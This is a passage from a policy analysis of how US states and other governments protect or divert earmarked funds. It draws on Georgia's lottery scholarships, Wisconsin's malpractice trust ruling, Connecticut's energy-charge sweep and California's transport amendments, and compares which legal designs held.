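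Extra spending on colleges may also have come at the expense of schools. Chakrabarti, Gorton and Roy (*Getting Ahead by Spending More?*, 2018) studied 27 states that introduced scholarships based on grades. State funding for schools fell by about $200 per pupil, or 5 percent, and local taxpayers made up most of the difference. The states were paying for more students to go to college, which left less for everything else. The evidence is only suggestive for lotteries, because only seven of the 27 states used them to fund the scholarships. Some results also lose statistical significance under a stricter test that treats each state, rather than each county or school district, as the unit affected.

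### Georgia's HOPE scholarship

Georgia put its lottery money into new programmes, while most states added theirs to existing school budgets. When Governor Zell Miller asked voters to approve a lottery in 1992, he promised to spend the proceeds on college scholarships, free pre-kindergarten classes for four-year-olds, classroom technology and building work. The voters wrote the lottery into the state constitution, and a 1998 amendment gave the scholarships and pre-kindergarten priority for the money.

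The HOPE scholarship, which began in 1993, helped pay for tuition, fees and books for Georgia students who had a B average in high school and kept it at college. By 2000 it had helped 488,000 high school graduates, according to McCrary and Condrey in *The Georgia Lottery*. They argue that the lottery was popular because it created groups with a stake in it, such as the parents of teenagers and of small children. Students also felt that they had earned the money.

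This design made simple supplanting impossible at first, because Georgia had no existing HOPE budget to cut. It also made the results easy to check, because parents would notice if a promised scholarship did not arrive, even if they never read a state budget.

Lauth and Robbins (2002), in *The Georgia Lottery and State Appropriations for Education*, compared education spending before and after the lottery and concluded that Georgia had not cut its own education funding by the full amount the lottery raised. They credited the design of the programmes, an unusually open budget process, the governor's commitment and a strong economy, which left the state no need to divert the money. Because the study covered the 1990s, it could not show how well the design would hold up in a recession.

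The recession that began in late 2007 put more pressure on ordinary education funding. Georgia's 2013 budget gave the state university system 19.9 percent less in ordinary funding than it had received in 2009, according to the Georgia Budget and Policy Institute (2012), a research group. The lottery-funded HOPE scholarship may have made such cuts easier, because its awards rose with tuition until 2011. Until then, if the state cut a university's grant and the university raised tuition to compensate, the lottery would pay part of the increase. The recession alone could explain the cuts, since states across the country were short of money, but giving a new programme its own budget doesn't protect other education budgets.

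### The cuts of 2011

By 2011 Georgia's lottery-funded programmes cost more than the lottery raised, and officials expected the reserves to run out by 2013. On 22 February, Governor Nathan Deal's allies introduced a bill to cut the scholarship, and the legislature passed it on 10 March. The Georgia Budget and Policy Institute (2011) estimated that Deal's proposed changes to the main scholarship would save $271 million in a year.

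The law tied the award to lottery revenue instead of tuition. Students with a B average would initially get 90 percent of the previous year's tuition, according to the Office of Governor Nathan Deal's *HOPE, Pre-K remain national leaders* (2011). The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Some students, parents prepare for less HOPE* reported that the $300 book allowance would end and that the scholarship would cover less of the compulsory fees. A new Zell Miller Scholarship kept full tuition for students who had an average of at least 3.7 out of 4 and high scores on a national test, or who had finished first or second in their class.

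Students protested and asked for an exemption for current scholarship recipients. They did not get a formal exemption, according to Georgia Tech, but the oldest students paid a fixed tuition rate that the smaller award was likely to cover.

These cuts were not a diversion, because the legislature did not send the money anywhere else. The programme's recipients had enough influence to keep lottery money in education, but even a strong earmark could not protect them from weak ticket sales.

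Georgia later overcorrected by saving too much. The law requires a reserve equal to half of the previous year's net lottery proceeds. At one point the state held twice that, including more than $600 million with no assigned purpose, according to the Georgia Budget and Policy Institute's *Georgia's Lottery*. A bigger cushion was a reasonable goal after a near-collapse, but the extra saving came at the expense of students who received smaller awards while the balance grew.

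### Why a ban on supplanting is hard to enforce

Georgia's lottery law requires the money to enhance the state's education funding, not supplant it. A student who sued over the cuts to university funding after 2009 would have had to prove that Georgia would have cut less without the lottery. That would have been hard for a judge to decide for one state in one year, since even economists with decades of data from 50 states disagree about how much lottery money replaces other education funding on average.

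In *The Georgia Lottery*, a report on the lottery's first years, the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts used a simpler measure, education's share of all state appropriations. That share is easy to calculate, and a sharp fall would be a warning. But it can stay level while education spending falls, if the legislature cuts everything else by the same proportion.

A maintenance-of-effort rule avoids the guesswork by requiring a government to keep its ordinary spending at a set level to receive the earmarked money. The level is hard to choose. Under Title I, the main federal grant for schools with many poor pupils, a school district can lose part of its grant if its state and local funding falls below 90 percent of the previous year's level. A district could therefore comply while its funding fell by 10 percent a year, or 27 percent over three years. The education secretary can also waive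 the rule if a district's revenue drops sharply, which is when supplanting is most tempting.

A fixed baseline, like the 2008 level in the federal public health fund's rule, prevents that kind of gradual decline, but inflation reduces its real value. Linking the baseline to prices and the number of pupils would make the rule much stronger. But in a recession, a state would have to cut hospital funding or raise taxes to protect its schools, and legislators would be under great pressure to suspend the rule.

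Legislatures can usually loosen these requirements by passing an ordinary law. North Carolina originally required 35 percent of its lottery revenue to go to education, a much simpler rule than maintenance of effort because anyone could check it from the lottery's own accounts. The legislature turned the requirement into a guideline in its 2007 budget, and education's share had fallen to 16 percent by fiscal 2025, according to North State Journal's *Audit* (2026).

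## Levies paid by doctors, electricity customers and drivers

People who pay an earmarked levy may have a stronger claim to the money than members of the public who only hope to benefit from it. Doctors in Wisconsin, electricity customers in Connecticut and drivers in California all paid charges for a stated purpose, and each state later used some of the money to balance its budget. The doctors and the electricity customers both sued, but only the doctors won. Californians amended their constitution four times, but the state kept finding drivers' money that the amendments did not cover.

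### Wisconsin's malpractice fund

Wisconsin set up the Injured Patients and Families Compensation Fund in 1975 because malpractice insurance was becoming expensive and hard to find. Doctors and hospitals buy ordinary insurance up to a limit, which was $1 million per claim by 2007, and the fund pays whatever a patient wins above that. They pay the fund an annual fee, and a doctor who refuses cannot practise. The fund covered more than 13,400 providers, according to the Wisconsin Legislature's audit *Injured Patients and Families Compensation Fund* (2010).

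The 1975 law described the fund as money held "in trust". In 2003 the legislature strengthened this to an "irrevocable trust for the sole benefit of" the participating providers and "proper claimants", meaning patients with valid claims. The law also barred the state from using the money for any other purpose.

In October 2007 the legislature moved $200 million from the fund to Medicaid. It then cut Medicaid's general revenue by the same amount, so the transfer paid for no extra health care. The Wisconsin Department of Administration (2010) later told investors in the state's bonds that the money had gone to the general fund, which was true in effect. The budget act applied "notwithstanding" the trust clause, wording that is normally enough to override an earlier law.

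*Wisconsin Medical Society, Inc. v. Morgan*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2010 judgment in the doctors' case, shows that the fund had little money to spare. In June 2007 the fund held $798.5 million, but it expected to pay out most of that for injuries that had already happened, some of which could take 20 years to settle. Its surplus was $94.4 million, less than half of what the legislature took. It did not have the cash for the first instalment of $71.5 million, so the state covered $51.3 million from another account and charged the fund interest. By June 2009 the fund had a deficit of $109 million, and providers' fees rose by an average of 9.9 percent the following year.

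### Which words created a property right

The Wisconsin Medical Society, which represents more than 11,000 doctors, sued together with David Hoffmann, a doctor who paid into the fund. A trial court ruled for the state in 2008. It reasoned that doctors could not sell their interest in the fund, borrow against it or leave it to their children, and that they had already received the insurance they paid for.

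The Wisconsin Supreme Court reversed this ruling in July 2010 by five votes to two. Wisconsin's constitution forbids the state to take private property for public use without fair compensation. The court had to decide only whether the doctors had a property right in the fund, because nobody disputed that the state had taken the money, used it for a public purpose and paid nothing for it.

Justice David Prosser, writing for the majority, found that the fund met the ordinary test for a legal trust. It had a board of governors to act as trustees, two named groups of beneficiaries and several hundred million dollars. The beneficiaries of a trust have equitable title, a right to benefit from property that the trustees legally own. As beneficiaries, the providers therefore had a constitutionally protected property right.

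The most important phrase was "for the sole benefit of", followed by the names of two definite groups. Many state funds set money aside for a purpose, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that naming beneficiaries makes such a fund a formal trust. Later that year, the trust argument over Ohio's tobacco endowment failed partly because the endowment had no named beneficiaries. Prosser also distinguished a Michigan case in which the state had sold a public accident insurance fund and kept the proceeds. Michigan's courts allowed the sale, partly because an earlier case had found that the law on that fund's "trust" did not expressly identify a beneficiary.

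Prosser also relied on the word "irrevocable." He accepted that one legislature cannot bind another, but he thought this did not allow the state to take private property whenever it needed money. The legislature had created a trust and called it irrevocable, he wrote, and "We take the legislature at its word."

The money had come from the doctors, which also helped their case. The court said this "tends to confirm" their property interest, since the state had pooled private money instead of setting aside its own. But Prosser noted that the legislature could have paid for the trust out of general taxes, which would have made the legislature the trust's creator. He did not say whether such a trust would have been equally safe.

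From equitable title the court derived three more specific rights:

- The fund as a whole had to stay secure, even though no doctor had a separate account in it.
- The doctors were entitled to the fund's investment earnings, in the form of lower fees.
- The fund had to pay patients' judgments above the insurance limit.

Because of these rights, the court rejected the state's main defence, that the fund could still pay its claims. The state pointed to a clause in the 2007 act offering up to $100 million if the fund ran short. Prosser called this promise illusory, because nobody had set the money aside and the legislature could withdraw the offer as easily as it had taken the $200 million. The state's lawyers had also argued that the state could close the fund and keep everything except the money needed for existing claims. Prosser said the court was "frankly taken aback" by this argument,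 which would have left nothing for patients who had already been injured but had not yet filed a claim.

Even after the ruling, the legislature could probably close the fund to future injuries, provided that the fund paid for those that had already happened.

The court ordered the state to return the money with lost earnings and interest, and permanently barred further transfers under the 2007 act. By July 2011 the state had committed to repaying the fund, according to American Medical News (2011). An act that provided for the payment used a figure of $235 million, according to an extract that accompanies one published copy of the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in *Wis. Med. Soc'y Inc v. Morgan* (2010). The extra $35 million was presumably for the lost earnings and interest.

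### Was it only insurance?

Chief Justice Shirley Abrahamson, joined by Justice Ann Walsh Bradley, dissented in *Wisconsin Medical Society, Inc. v. Morgan* (2010). She treated the fund as compulsory state insurance, since doctors paid a fee and received cover. In her view, insurance buyers do not normally own a share of the insurer's reserves, and wanting the lowest possible premium does not give them a property right.

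She also thought the majority had read too much into the word "trust". Wisconsin's statutes list a transportation fund, a conservation fund and many others as trust funds, and the legislature regularly moves money out of them. The doctors also could not have created a trust by paying their fees, because the creator of a trust has to intend to create one, and the doctors paid because they were legally required to.

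Her best evidence was the history of the 2003 amendment. The original bill gave providers and claimants "contractual rights in all assets of the fund". Legislators deleted that phrase and inserted "irrevocable" before "trust". According to the drafting records, the new word did not take away the legislature's right to amend the law later.

The majority replied that a contract is only one of several sources of property. That may be legally correct, but it does not explain why legislators would have removed the clearest words for giving up control of the money if they meant to give it up. Abrahamson was probably right about what they intended, but the doctors had only the enacted text to go by, and an irrevocable trust for somebody's sole benefit seems about as plain a warning as later legislatures could get.

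The judges also disagreed about whether the state's pension rulings applied to the malpractice fund. Wisconsin's courts had long protected public employees' retirement funds, and in 1960 they stopped the legislature from using teachers' pension money even to pay for a study of the pension system. Prosser extended the same reasoning to the malpractice fund. Abrahamson objected that public employees had personal accounts and a statute that gave them contractual rights, while doctors had neither.

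In the same year, New Hampshire's highest court relied on contract law to reach a result similar to Wisconsin's. New Hampshire had tried to move surplus money from a malpractice insurance association into its general fund. The association's policies entitled policyholders to share in its earnings, so the transfer broke a contract. Wisconsin's doctors had no such policy, which is why the wording of their statute mattered so much.

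Anonymous sources told the Wisconsin Law Journal (2010) that the ruling would restrict raids on similar funds but would not protect all of them. The legislature can probably still take money from the transport and conservation funds on Abrahamson's list unless their statutes also name beneficiaries.

### Connecticut's electricity charges

Most electricity customers in Connecticut pay charges that fund energy efficiency and clean energy. The legislature created the charges in 1998, and two private companies, Eversource and United Illuminating, collect them from about 1.5 million customers. They raise about $156 million a year for an efficiency fund and $27 million for a clean energy fund. The Connecticut Green Bank, a "quasi-public" lender, manages the clean energy fund. Seven municipal utilities serve another 125,000 customers, who do not pay the charges and cannot use the programmes they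 fund.

In 2017 an emergency budget act ordered the two funds to hand over $77.5 million a year for two years. Bloomberg Law's *Connecticut Wins Suit Over Energy Fund Transfer to General Fund* (2020) reports that a second law reduced the 2019 payment by $10 million. The total was therefore $145 million, about 40 percent of what the charges raised over the two years, or nearly $100 per customer.

Supporters of the funds hoped that a new governor, Ned Lamont, and the legislature would use a budget surplus to put the money back. The 2019 session ended on 5 June without restoring any of it, according to *Energy Fund Raids Have Stopped* (2019) by Holland & Knight, a law firm that represented the customers in court.

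A group of customers, energy firms and charities had sued in federal court in May 2018. The customers argued that the sweep impaired a contract, which the US Constitution forbids states to do. Their service agreements with the electricity companies incorporated the approved rates, known as tariffs, which explained what each charge was for. Some bills labelled one item "Conservation Charge". The customers said that paying this charge gave them a right to have the money spent on conservation.

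They lost in the trial court and again on appeal. In *Colon de Mejias v. Lamont* (2020), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Connecticut, looked for a contract in two places.

The first was the energy statutes. Courts presume that a statute only sets a policy, which the legislature may change, unless the legislature clearly intended to bind the state by contract. The judges cited an Indiana statute as an example of one that did bind the state. It described how to make and cancel contracts and used the word "contract" more than twenty times. Connecticut's statutes required regulators to impose the charges and managers to spend the money on efficiency and clean energy, but did not mention contracts.

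The customers' agreements with the companies were contracts, but in them the companies promised only electricity at an approved price. The trial judge had called the explanation of the charges "purely descriptive", and the appeals court agreed that it did not limit how the state could use the money once the companies had collected it. The customers also claimed that a new use for the charges needed the regulator's approval, just as a new price would, but the judges answered that the price had not changed.

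The customers then argued that the sweep amounted to a tax on them alone. This was their most appealing argument, because customers of municipal utilities had contributed nothing through their bills to closing the same deficit. But a tax transfers property from people to the government, and the court decided that the money had stopped belonging to the customers when they paid their bills. Their complaint was therefore about how the state spent its own revenue, which federal courts rarely let taxpayers sue over.

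The court asked whether Connecticut's electricity customers could use the money, earn income from it or transfer it to somebody else, to decide whether they still had any property in the funds. The trial court in Wisconsin had used much the same test against the doctors before the state's highest court turned to trust law. Connecticut's statutes had no wording like Wisconsin's for the customers to rely on. They reserved the money for purposes such as promoting investment in clean energy, and did not place it in trust for the people who paid.

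The trial judge declined to rule on the state-law claims. According to the Climate Litigation Database, one of these was that the sweep violated the laws that created the funds. That claim would have been hard to win, because the legislature that passed those laws also passed the sweep.

### Four amendments in California

California's voters have passed four amendments to the state constitution, known as propositions, to try to protect the taxes and fees that drivers pay. Each one protected particular revenues against particular uses.

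| Amendment | Protection added | Exception or gap left | What the state did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 42 (2002) | Reserved most of the gasoline sales tax for transport | The legislature could suspend the transfer in a fiscal crisis, with no constitutional duty to repay | Suspended part of the transfer in 2003–04 and all of it in 2004–05 |
| Proposition 1A (2006) | Turned suspensions into loans, with interest | Two loans in any ten years, and nothing to stop the state from abolishing the tax | Replaced the gasoline sales tax with a more flexible tax in 2010 |
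| Proposition 22 (2010) | Banned loans of fuel excise tax and restricted its use for bond payments | Did not explicitly cover vehicle weight fees | Used weight fees for bond payments |
| Proposition 69 (2018) | Reserved a new vehicle fee and a rise in the diesel sales tax for transport | Left weight fees as they were | Went on using weight fees for bond payments |

Before 2010 California charged an excise tax of 18 cents a gallon on gasoline and a sales tax on its price. The state constitution reserved the excise tax for roads and certain other transport uses. Most of the sales tax paid for schools, prisons, health care and other general needs until Proposition 42 moved it to a Transportation Investment Fund.

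Proposition 42 let the state suspend this transfer when it was short of money. Suspension required a two-thirds vote of the legislature, according to SPUR (2006), a San Francisco planning group. The legislature suspended the transfer twice in the first few years. An ordinary law required the state to repay the money with interest, but the amendment itself did not address repayment, according to *Proposition 1A* (2006) by the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises California's legislature on the budget. The repayment law had some effect, since the governor's 2006–07 budget proposed repaying $920 million early.

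Proposition 1A constitutionally required the state to repay any suspended transfer with interest within three years. The state could suspend the transfer only twice in ten years, and it had to repay the first loan before taking a second. It also had to repay the money from the 2003 to 2005 suspensions by June 2016.

These were sensible terms for an emergency loan because they let the legislature use the money in a bad year but made it hard to keep. However, they applied only to the gasoline sales tax, which the state abolished less than four years later.

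### The 2010 tax swap

In March 2010 California replaced the sales tax on gasoline with an additional excise tax of 17.3 cents a gallon. The rate would change every year so that the new tax raised as much as the old one would have. Drivers paid about the same, but the state could use the money more freely because the constitution had looser rules for excise taxes.

Those rules, unlike the rules for the sales tax, let the state use excise tax to repay bonds it had sold to build roads. Voters had approved nearly $30 billion of transport bonds in 2006 and 2008, and the state normally repaid such bonds from its general fund. The state could also borrow excise tax on easier terms than sales tax. It could borrow if the governor declared a fiscal emergency or if the state expected general revenue to fall. It had to repay a budget loan within three years but owed no interest, according to the California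 Budget & Policy Center, a research group.

According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2011-12 Budget* (2011), the 2010–11 budget used $491 million of excise tax for bond payments and borrowed another $762 million. With smaller sums from other transport accounts, the general fund was to gain about $1.6 billion in one year and about $1 billion a year in the longer term.

The bond payments complied with the constitution because the fuel tax still paid for roads, but they were a form of supplanting, because the general fund would otherwise have repaid the bonds. The state could reasonably argue that it was fair to ask drivers to pay for roads they benefit from. Local roads also kept their funding under the swap. The mass transport account had received a large share of the sales tax, and a higher sales tax on diesel replaced only part of what it lost.

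### Weight fees

Local governments and transport groups were already campaigning for a stricter amendment. Nearly 61 percent of voters approved it that November, according to Ballotpedia's page *California Proposition 22, Ban on State Borrowing from Local Governments (2010)*. Under the ballot text published by Marin County, the amendment would "conclusively and completely prohibit" state politicians from diverting or borrowing money dedicated to transport or local services.

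Proposition 22 banned the state from borrowing fuel excise tax revenue, including through the short-term loans of $1 billion or more that it often used to manage its cash. It also restricted the use of this revenue for bond payments. If the state brought back the gasoline sales tax, that money would have to go to transport whatever the condition of the budget. A local government could sue under the amendment, and if it won, the state had to pay without another vote of the legislature.

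But the drafters wrote the measure in late 2009, months before the governor proposed the tax swap, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 California propositions could undo budget patch*. They had no reason to expect the state's next move, which involved vehicle weight fees. California charges these fees mainly on heavy trucks and had been spending them on highway repairs and running the transport department.

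The governor's January 2011 budget proposed using the weight fees to repay transport bonds, since Proposition 22 did not explicitly forbid it. Fuel excise tax would replace the weight fees in the highway account, so the highway programmes would receive as much as before. No excise tax would go directly to the bonds, and the general fund would still gain. The Legislative Analyst's Office expected the whole plan, including some loans, to provide roughly $1.6 billion in 2010–11, about as much as the original swap. The gain would be smaller in later years because bond payments would outgrow the weight fees.

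The office called the plan reasonable and suggested going further, for example by abolishing the diesel sales tax, whose revenue had to go largely to transit, and raising weight fees by the same amount. Any legislature that can choose which taxes to levy can use this method of shifting from a tax whose revenue the constitution protects well to one whose revenue it protects poorly.

The legislature adopted the weight-fee plan in March 2011. It had to pass the swap again at the same time because voters had also approved Proposition 26 in November 2010. That measure would have cancelled the new excise tax within a year unless two-thirds of each chamber voted to keep it.

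California raised several transport taxes in 2017. Proposition 69, passed in June 2018, reserved for transport the revenue from a new annual vehicle fee and an increase in the diesel sales tax, and barred the state from lending that money to the general fund. The legislature put the amendment on the ballot, which gave voters some assurance about taxes they were already being asked to accept. The amendment did not give the older weight fees the same protection.

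### How the states justified taking the money

All three states said they needed the money for something more urgent. Wisconsin's legislators told the public that other state health programmes needed the $200 million, American Medical News reported. They had a fair point, since Medicaid had immediate bills and the malpractice fund held a large sum that would not be needed for years. The Wisconsin Supreme Court said it was "sensitive to the changing needs of state government" but gave those needs no weight once it had found that the money was private property. A state can still take private property it needs, but it has to pay for it even when its budget is short.

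Connecticut called its 2017 law an emergency budget act, and Save the Sound, an environmental group on the customers' side, agreed in *Energy Funds appeal gets oral argument in NYC* that the sweep filled a deficit. The Second Circuit did not have to decide how serious the emergency was, because there was no contract to break. Even a clear contract might not have protected the energy funds, because Connecticut could have raised the emergency as a second defence. The court noted that the constitutional ban on impairing contracts still leaves a state some power to protect its people's vital interests.

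California law accepted emergencies as a reason to divert transport money, through exceptions in Propositions 42 and 1A. Choosing between transport and other services could be painful. In 2006 the California Budget & Policy Center pointed out that $1.4 billion, roughly what Proposition 42 reserved for transport, would cover the state's combined spending on foster care, child welfare and the Healthy Families health insurance programme.

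Proposition 22 removed the emergency exception for fuel taxes. Its official summary, *Prohibits the State from Borrowing or Taking Funds Used for Transportation, Redevelopment*, told voters that the state could not delay the money "even during a period of severe fiscal hardship". The Legislative Analyst's Office warned in *Proposition 22* (2010) that the limits on fuel taxes would leave about $1 billion less for other programmes that year and cost the general fund about as much every year for the next couple of decades. Voters approved the measure during a budget crisis, and the governor proposed the weight-fee plan two months later.

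## Which legal designs held and which failed

California's drivers lost money despite constitutional protection, while Wisconsin's doctors got theirs back under an ordinary statute. Whether a fund's money is protected therefore depends not only on the kind of law that created the fund, but also on who can change the rule, who can sue over it, and whether its wording covers the specific action the government wants to take.

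| Fund | Where the rule appears | Who holds the money | Who can change the rule | Who can sue | Yearly vote to spend? | Unspent balance | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State tobacco payments | No rule in the settlement; some state laws | State treasuries, or bondholders after a sale | Each legislature | Nobody, under the settlement | Usually | 12% unallocated, 2000–05 | 30% went to shortfalls and general purposes |
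| Ohio tobacco endowment | Statute | State treasurer, outside the treasury | Legislature | Two ex-smokers and a charity tried and lost | No | About $270m | Emptied in 2008 |
| Oklahoma tobacco trust | Constitution | The trust | Voters | The trust | No | About $2.2bn | Intact so far |
| Opioid settlements | Agreements and state laws | States, cities and counties | The parties; states can redivide the money within limits | States and companies; local governments in part | Varies | At least a third of the first $6bn | Few proven breaches, some supplanting |
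| Prevention Fund | Federal statute | US Treasury | Congress | Nobody, against a new law | No, but Congress picks programmes yearly | Up to $2bn for each future year | Lost about 40% |
| IRS grant | Federal statute | US Treasury | Congress | Nobody, against a new law | No | Most of $79.4bn when the cuts began | Lost two-thirds |
| Public broadcasting | Federal statute | US Treasury, until payment | Congress | Nobody, against a new law | Yes, two years ahead | $1.07bn | Lost all of it |
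| UK Road Fund | Act of Parliament | The government | Parliament | Nobody, against a new act | No, until 1937 | At least £19m | Absorbed into the general budget |
| UK National Lottery | Act; additionality by convention | Fund under the culture secretary | Ministers by order, or Parliament | Charities, with little legal basis | No | £2.7bn in 2004 | About £1.1bn moved to the Olympics |
| Georgia lottery | Constitution and statute | The state | Voters; legislature sets awards | Students, with a hard case to prove | Yes | Over $600m unassigned at one point | Stayed in education; awards cut in 2011 |
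| Wisconsin malpractice fund | Statute naming beneficiaries | Board, as trustees | Legislature, probably for future injuries only | Doctors and patients | No | $798.5m, of which $94.4m was surplus | State had to return $200m |
| Connecticut energy charges | Statute | Two energy funds | Legislature | Customers tried and lost | No | Sweep equalled 40% of two years' income | Lost $145m |
| California transport taxes | Constitution | State accounts | Voters; legislature can switch taxes | Local governments, since 2010 | Varies by tax | State mostly took new revenue | Voters closed gaps and the state found others |

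The strongest protections are constitutional text, as in Oklahoma, and a legal trust with named beneficiaries, as in Wisconsin, because each stopped a legislature that had already decided to act. An independent board and an earnings-only rule rank next, because they limit the damage but last only as long as the law that creates them. Lists of approved uses follow, since they discourage the most open diversions. Multi-year grants come after that, because they protect a programme if the legislature fails to act, but not if it decides to cut funding. Bans on supplanting are next to last, having rarely changed a budget, and reporting requirements are last because they don't forbid any diversion.

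### Constitutional text

A constitutional clause blocks sweeps and new uses of the money it covers. Oklahoma's voters rejected a 2020 change to the state's trust, and the court struck down a 2025 change. If the trust had been set up by statute, the legislature could have made both changes on its own.

The clause still lets lawmakers write a new question themselves and put it to the voters. As a small safeguard against misleading wording, Oklahoma's attorney general reviews each ballot title. In 2026 he found all four of the legislature's titles unclear, which allowed him to rewrite them, according to KGOU's *Up to 5 state questions from Oklahoma lawmakers coming up* (2026).

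A clause that protects one revenue also leaves other revenues and budgets exposed, and California's weight fees are the clearest example. Even if a state never diverts the protected tax, the revenue from it may shrink. Eno Center for Transportation's *Unboxing Transportation Lockboxes at the Ballot Box* points out that a "lockbox", an amendment that reserves transport revenue for transport, ties road funding to a fuel tax that inflation and more efficient cars erode. Voters can also repeal a tax increase that the lockbox was meant to protect.

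Constitutional protection also leaves lawmakers less flexibility. Oklahoma's voters wrote Medicaid expansion into the constitution in 2020, so when the state's Medicaid agency asked for nearly $500 million more in 2026, lawmakers could not narrow eligibility without another statewide vote. The expansion's growth accounted for only about $42 million of the request, according to KGOU's *Oklahoma Republicans fail to send Medicaid expansion ballot measure to voters* (2026), but a state that protects many programmes in this way will have little left to cut. Citizens Research Council of Michigan's *Earmarking State Tax Revenues* (2015) argues that earmarks in general get in the way of the most essential part of a lawmaker's job.

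After taking more than $1 billion from transport funds to balance the budget, Maryland's legislators offered voters a compromise amendment in 2014 that still allowed borrowing in a fiscal emergency, according to Planetizen's *Campaign 2014*. California's experience suggests that the constitution itself needs to set a deadline for repaying such loans.

### A legal trust with named beneficiaries

A legal trust blocks sweeps, even small ones, by giving someone other than the state a property right in the money. The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on an earlier pension case in which an association of prosecutors had defended a transfer as too small to affect anyone's benefits. The judges in that case replied that a small taking is still a taking, and that even a harmless transfer would set a precedent for further transfers that could eventually make the pension plan unsound.

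In the Wisconsin case, the state's lawyers cited cases from Michigan, Mississippi, Idaho and Rhode Island, but the court distinguished them because none involved expressly named beneficiaries and a board with fiduciary duties to them. In Ohio, Judge Gallagher cited two more rulings from 2010, in Arizona and Illinois, that left dedicated money under the legislature's control. These cases are not a fair sample, because judges choose the precedents they cite, but they suggest that several state courts ask similar questions.

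Paying into a fund does not by itself protect the money from diversion. In 1939, the Ohio Supreme Court said that patients' payments to state hospitals were public money, which the legislature could use for something else even if officials had earmarked it to repay bonds. The court later quoted that case when it ruled against the smokers. Arguing that a transfer is unfair doesn't help either. Chief Justice Abrahamson began her dissent in the doctors' case by granting that people might call the transfer unfair, then said that this did not make it unconstitutional.

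Trust law leaves a legislature free to cut other spending on the same purpose. It may also let lawmakers change the terms for the future. Wisconsin's courts, for example, allow the legislature to adjust public pension plans as long as the changes respect the trust's objectives. Trusts also suit only spending whose beneficiaries a statute can name, such as doctors and injured patients. This excludes research and public education, because nobody can list in advance the people who will benefit.

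To give earmarked money the protection of a trust, a legislature can also let the board create a separate legal entity to hold it. Ohio gave this power to its pension boards but not to its tobacco foundation.

### Independent boards and earnings-only rules

Fixed, staggered terms prevent a quick takeover of the board, but they don't stop a legislature from sweeping the fund. Ohio's 20 trustees had no way to stop the legislature from abolishing their foundation, while Oklahoma's seven directors were protected because the constitution set their terms. Voters can still remove that protection by amending the constitution. *House Joint Resolution 1050* (Harris, 2026) proposed an amendment that would have shortened the directors' terms and let the officials who appointed them dismiss them at will.

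Officials can also put pressure on how the money is invested, which the fixed terms do not protect. In Oklahoma, a separate board invests the money, and in 2026 it adopted a policy of weighing "Oklahoma values", along with environmental and social factors, when it hires investment managers. A board member challenged the policy, and a former attorney general warned of legal risks. Monies (2026) reported in *TSET investment policy on Oklahoma values draws legal questions* that the board still hired a new manager while it waited for the current attorney general's opinion. Nobody diverted any money, but a manager who picks investments for political reasons could earn less for the health programmes even if every director kept their seat.

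A rule that an endowment may spend only its earnings prevents any board from spending the capital. It also makes borrowing against the fund less attractive, since only a modest annual income can be pledged. A legislature can still pass a law liquidating the fund, unless the rule has constitutional or trust protection. Such a fund also takes a long time to produce substantial income. Oklahoma's trust earned more than $160 million a year by late 2025, according to NonDoc (2025), after 25 years of payments and investment returns.

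### Lists, bans and reports

An approved-use list blocks the simplest diversion, which is to pay the money into the general budget. The opioid agreements blocked this much better than the tobacco settlement did. A list doesn't stop officials from stretching its categories or from using the money to replace existing funding for the same purpose (supplanting). If the list is in an ordinary statute, as North Carolina's lottery percentages were, the legislature can also rewrite it.

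Of these features, only a ban on supplanting is aimed at a government's other spending. Its weak point is the spending baseline. Georgia's ban had no baseline, and inflation eroded the one in the Prevention Fund's rule. A ban also needs someone outside the government who can sue to enforce it, and the commission in Washington, D.C., could only advise.

Reporting duties don't prevent any form of diversion, because a public body can report that it diverted money and still comply. Stronger rules depend on good records, which Arizona's prisons lacked when officials disputed how the prisons had used opioid money.

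### Grants for several years

A multi-year or permanent appropriation keeps a programme funded if the legislature deadlocks or forgets to renew it. The money can still be rescinded or used to offset other spending. The longer appropriation can even make this easier, because cutting later years of funding looks like savings on paper.

Paying the money out early closes those routes, but the government would lose control of a badly run programme. It could instead pay an outside trustee in stages, with each payment depending on the recipient's finished work, though Congress could still cancel the later stages.

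### Why protected money may add little

All the features that protect a balance apply to one account, so they can't ensure additionality, meaning that the earmarked money adds to total spending on its purpose rather than replacing other funds. Suppose a state puts $100 million into an endowment that pays out 4 percent a year. If the endowment gives that $4 million to clinics and the legislature cuts its own grant to them by $2 million, the clinics gain only $2 million, even though the capital is safe and every payment meets the rules.

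When an earmark pays for something new, such as tobacco prevention or Georgia's HOPE scholarship, the state has no existing spending on it to cut. A weak earmark for a new program may therefore add more money than a strong earmark for something the state has always paid for.

*Earmarking and the business cycle* tested whether American states use earmarked revenue for public universities to replace money from their general funds. Over the decade studied, earmarked revenue supplied a growing share of funding and general-fund contributions fell, while total appropriations rose on average. Regression analysis showed that states replaced a substantial part of their general-fund contributions with earmarked revenue. To the researchers' surprise, states did so about as much in good years as in recessions.

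That result distinguishes supplanting from sweeps. A state can use earmarked money to replace its usual spending even without an emergency, so a fund that survived a recession may already have lost much of its value in the years before the downturn. However, the study covers only higher education, where states can also let tuition rise.

### Why large balances attract sweeps

The Volcker Alliance's *Budget Maneuvers* counts 49 American states that are legally required to balance their budgets, while Vermont does so by tradition. It describes transfers from special funds as a common way to cover a shortfall. A special fund with a large balance is unusually convenient because the state can take the money without raising taxes or closing an office that year, and most of the people disappointed have not yet been promised a grant.

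Sweeping dedicated accounts also closes a budget gap only once. Louisiana closed a $500 million gap in November 2015 with budget cuts and sweeps of dedicated accounts, but faced a new $900 million gap a few months later, according to Pew Charitable Trusts (2022). Lawmakers then had to raise taxes and cut spending.

The advice to keep balances low is hard to follow for a fund with long-term obligations. In 2005, the board of Wisconsin's malpractice fund adopted a policy of setting fees to keep the fund's surplus close to zero. Two years later, the fund still needed large reserves for old injuries, and the legislature took part of them. Such a fund should publish what it owes next to what it holds, but this may not be enough to protect it, since Wisconsin's legislators could have found both figures.

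A low balance does not keep a fund safe, as Connecticut's sweep of energy charges showed, and a large fund can survive. Oklahoma's trust is many times larger than Ohio's was. Its size is probably why lawmakers keep proposing to take some of it, but the state constitution has stopped them.

### What research on more states shows

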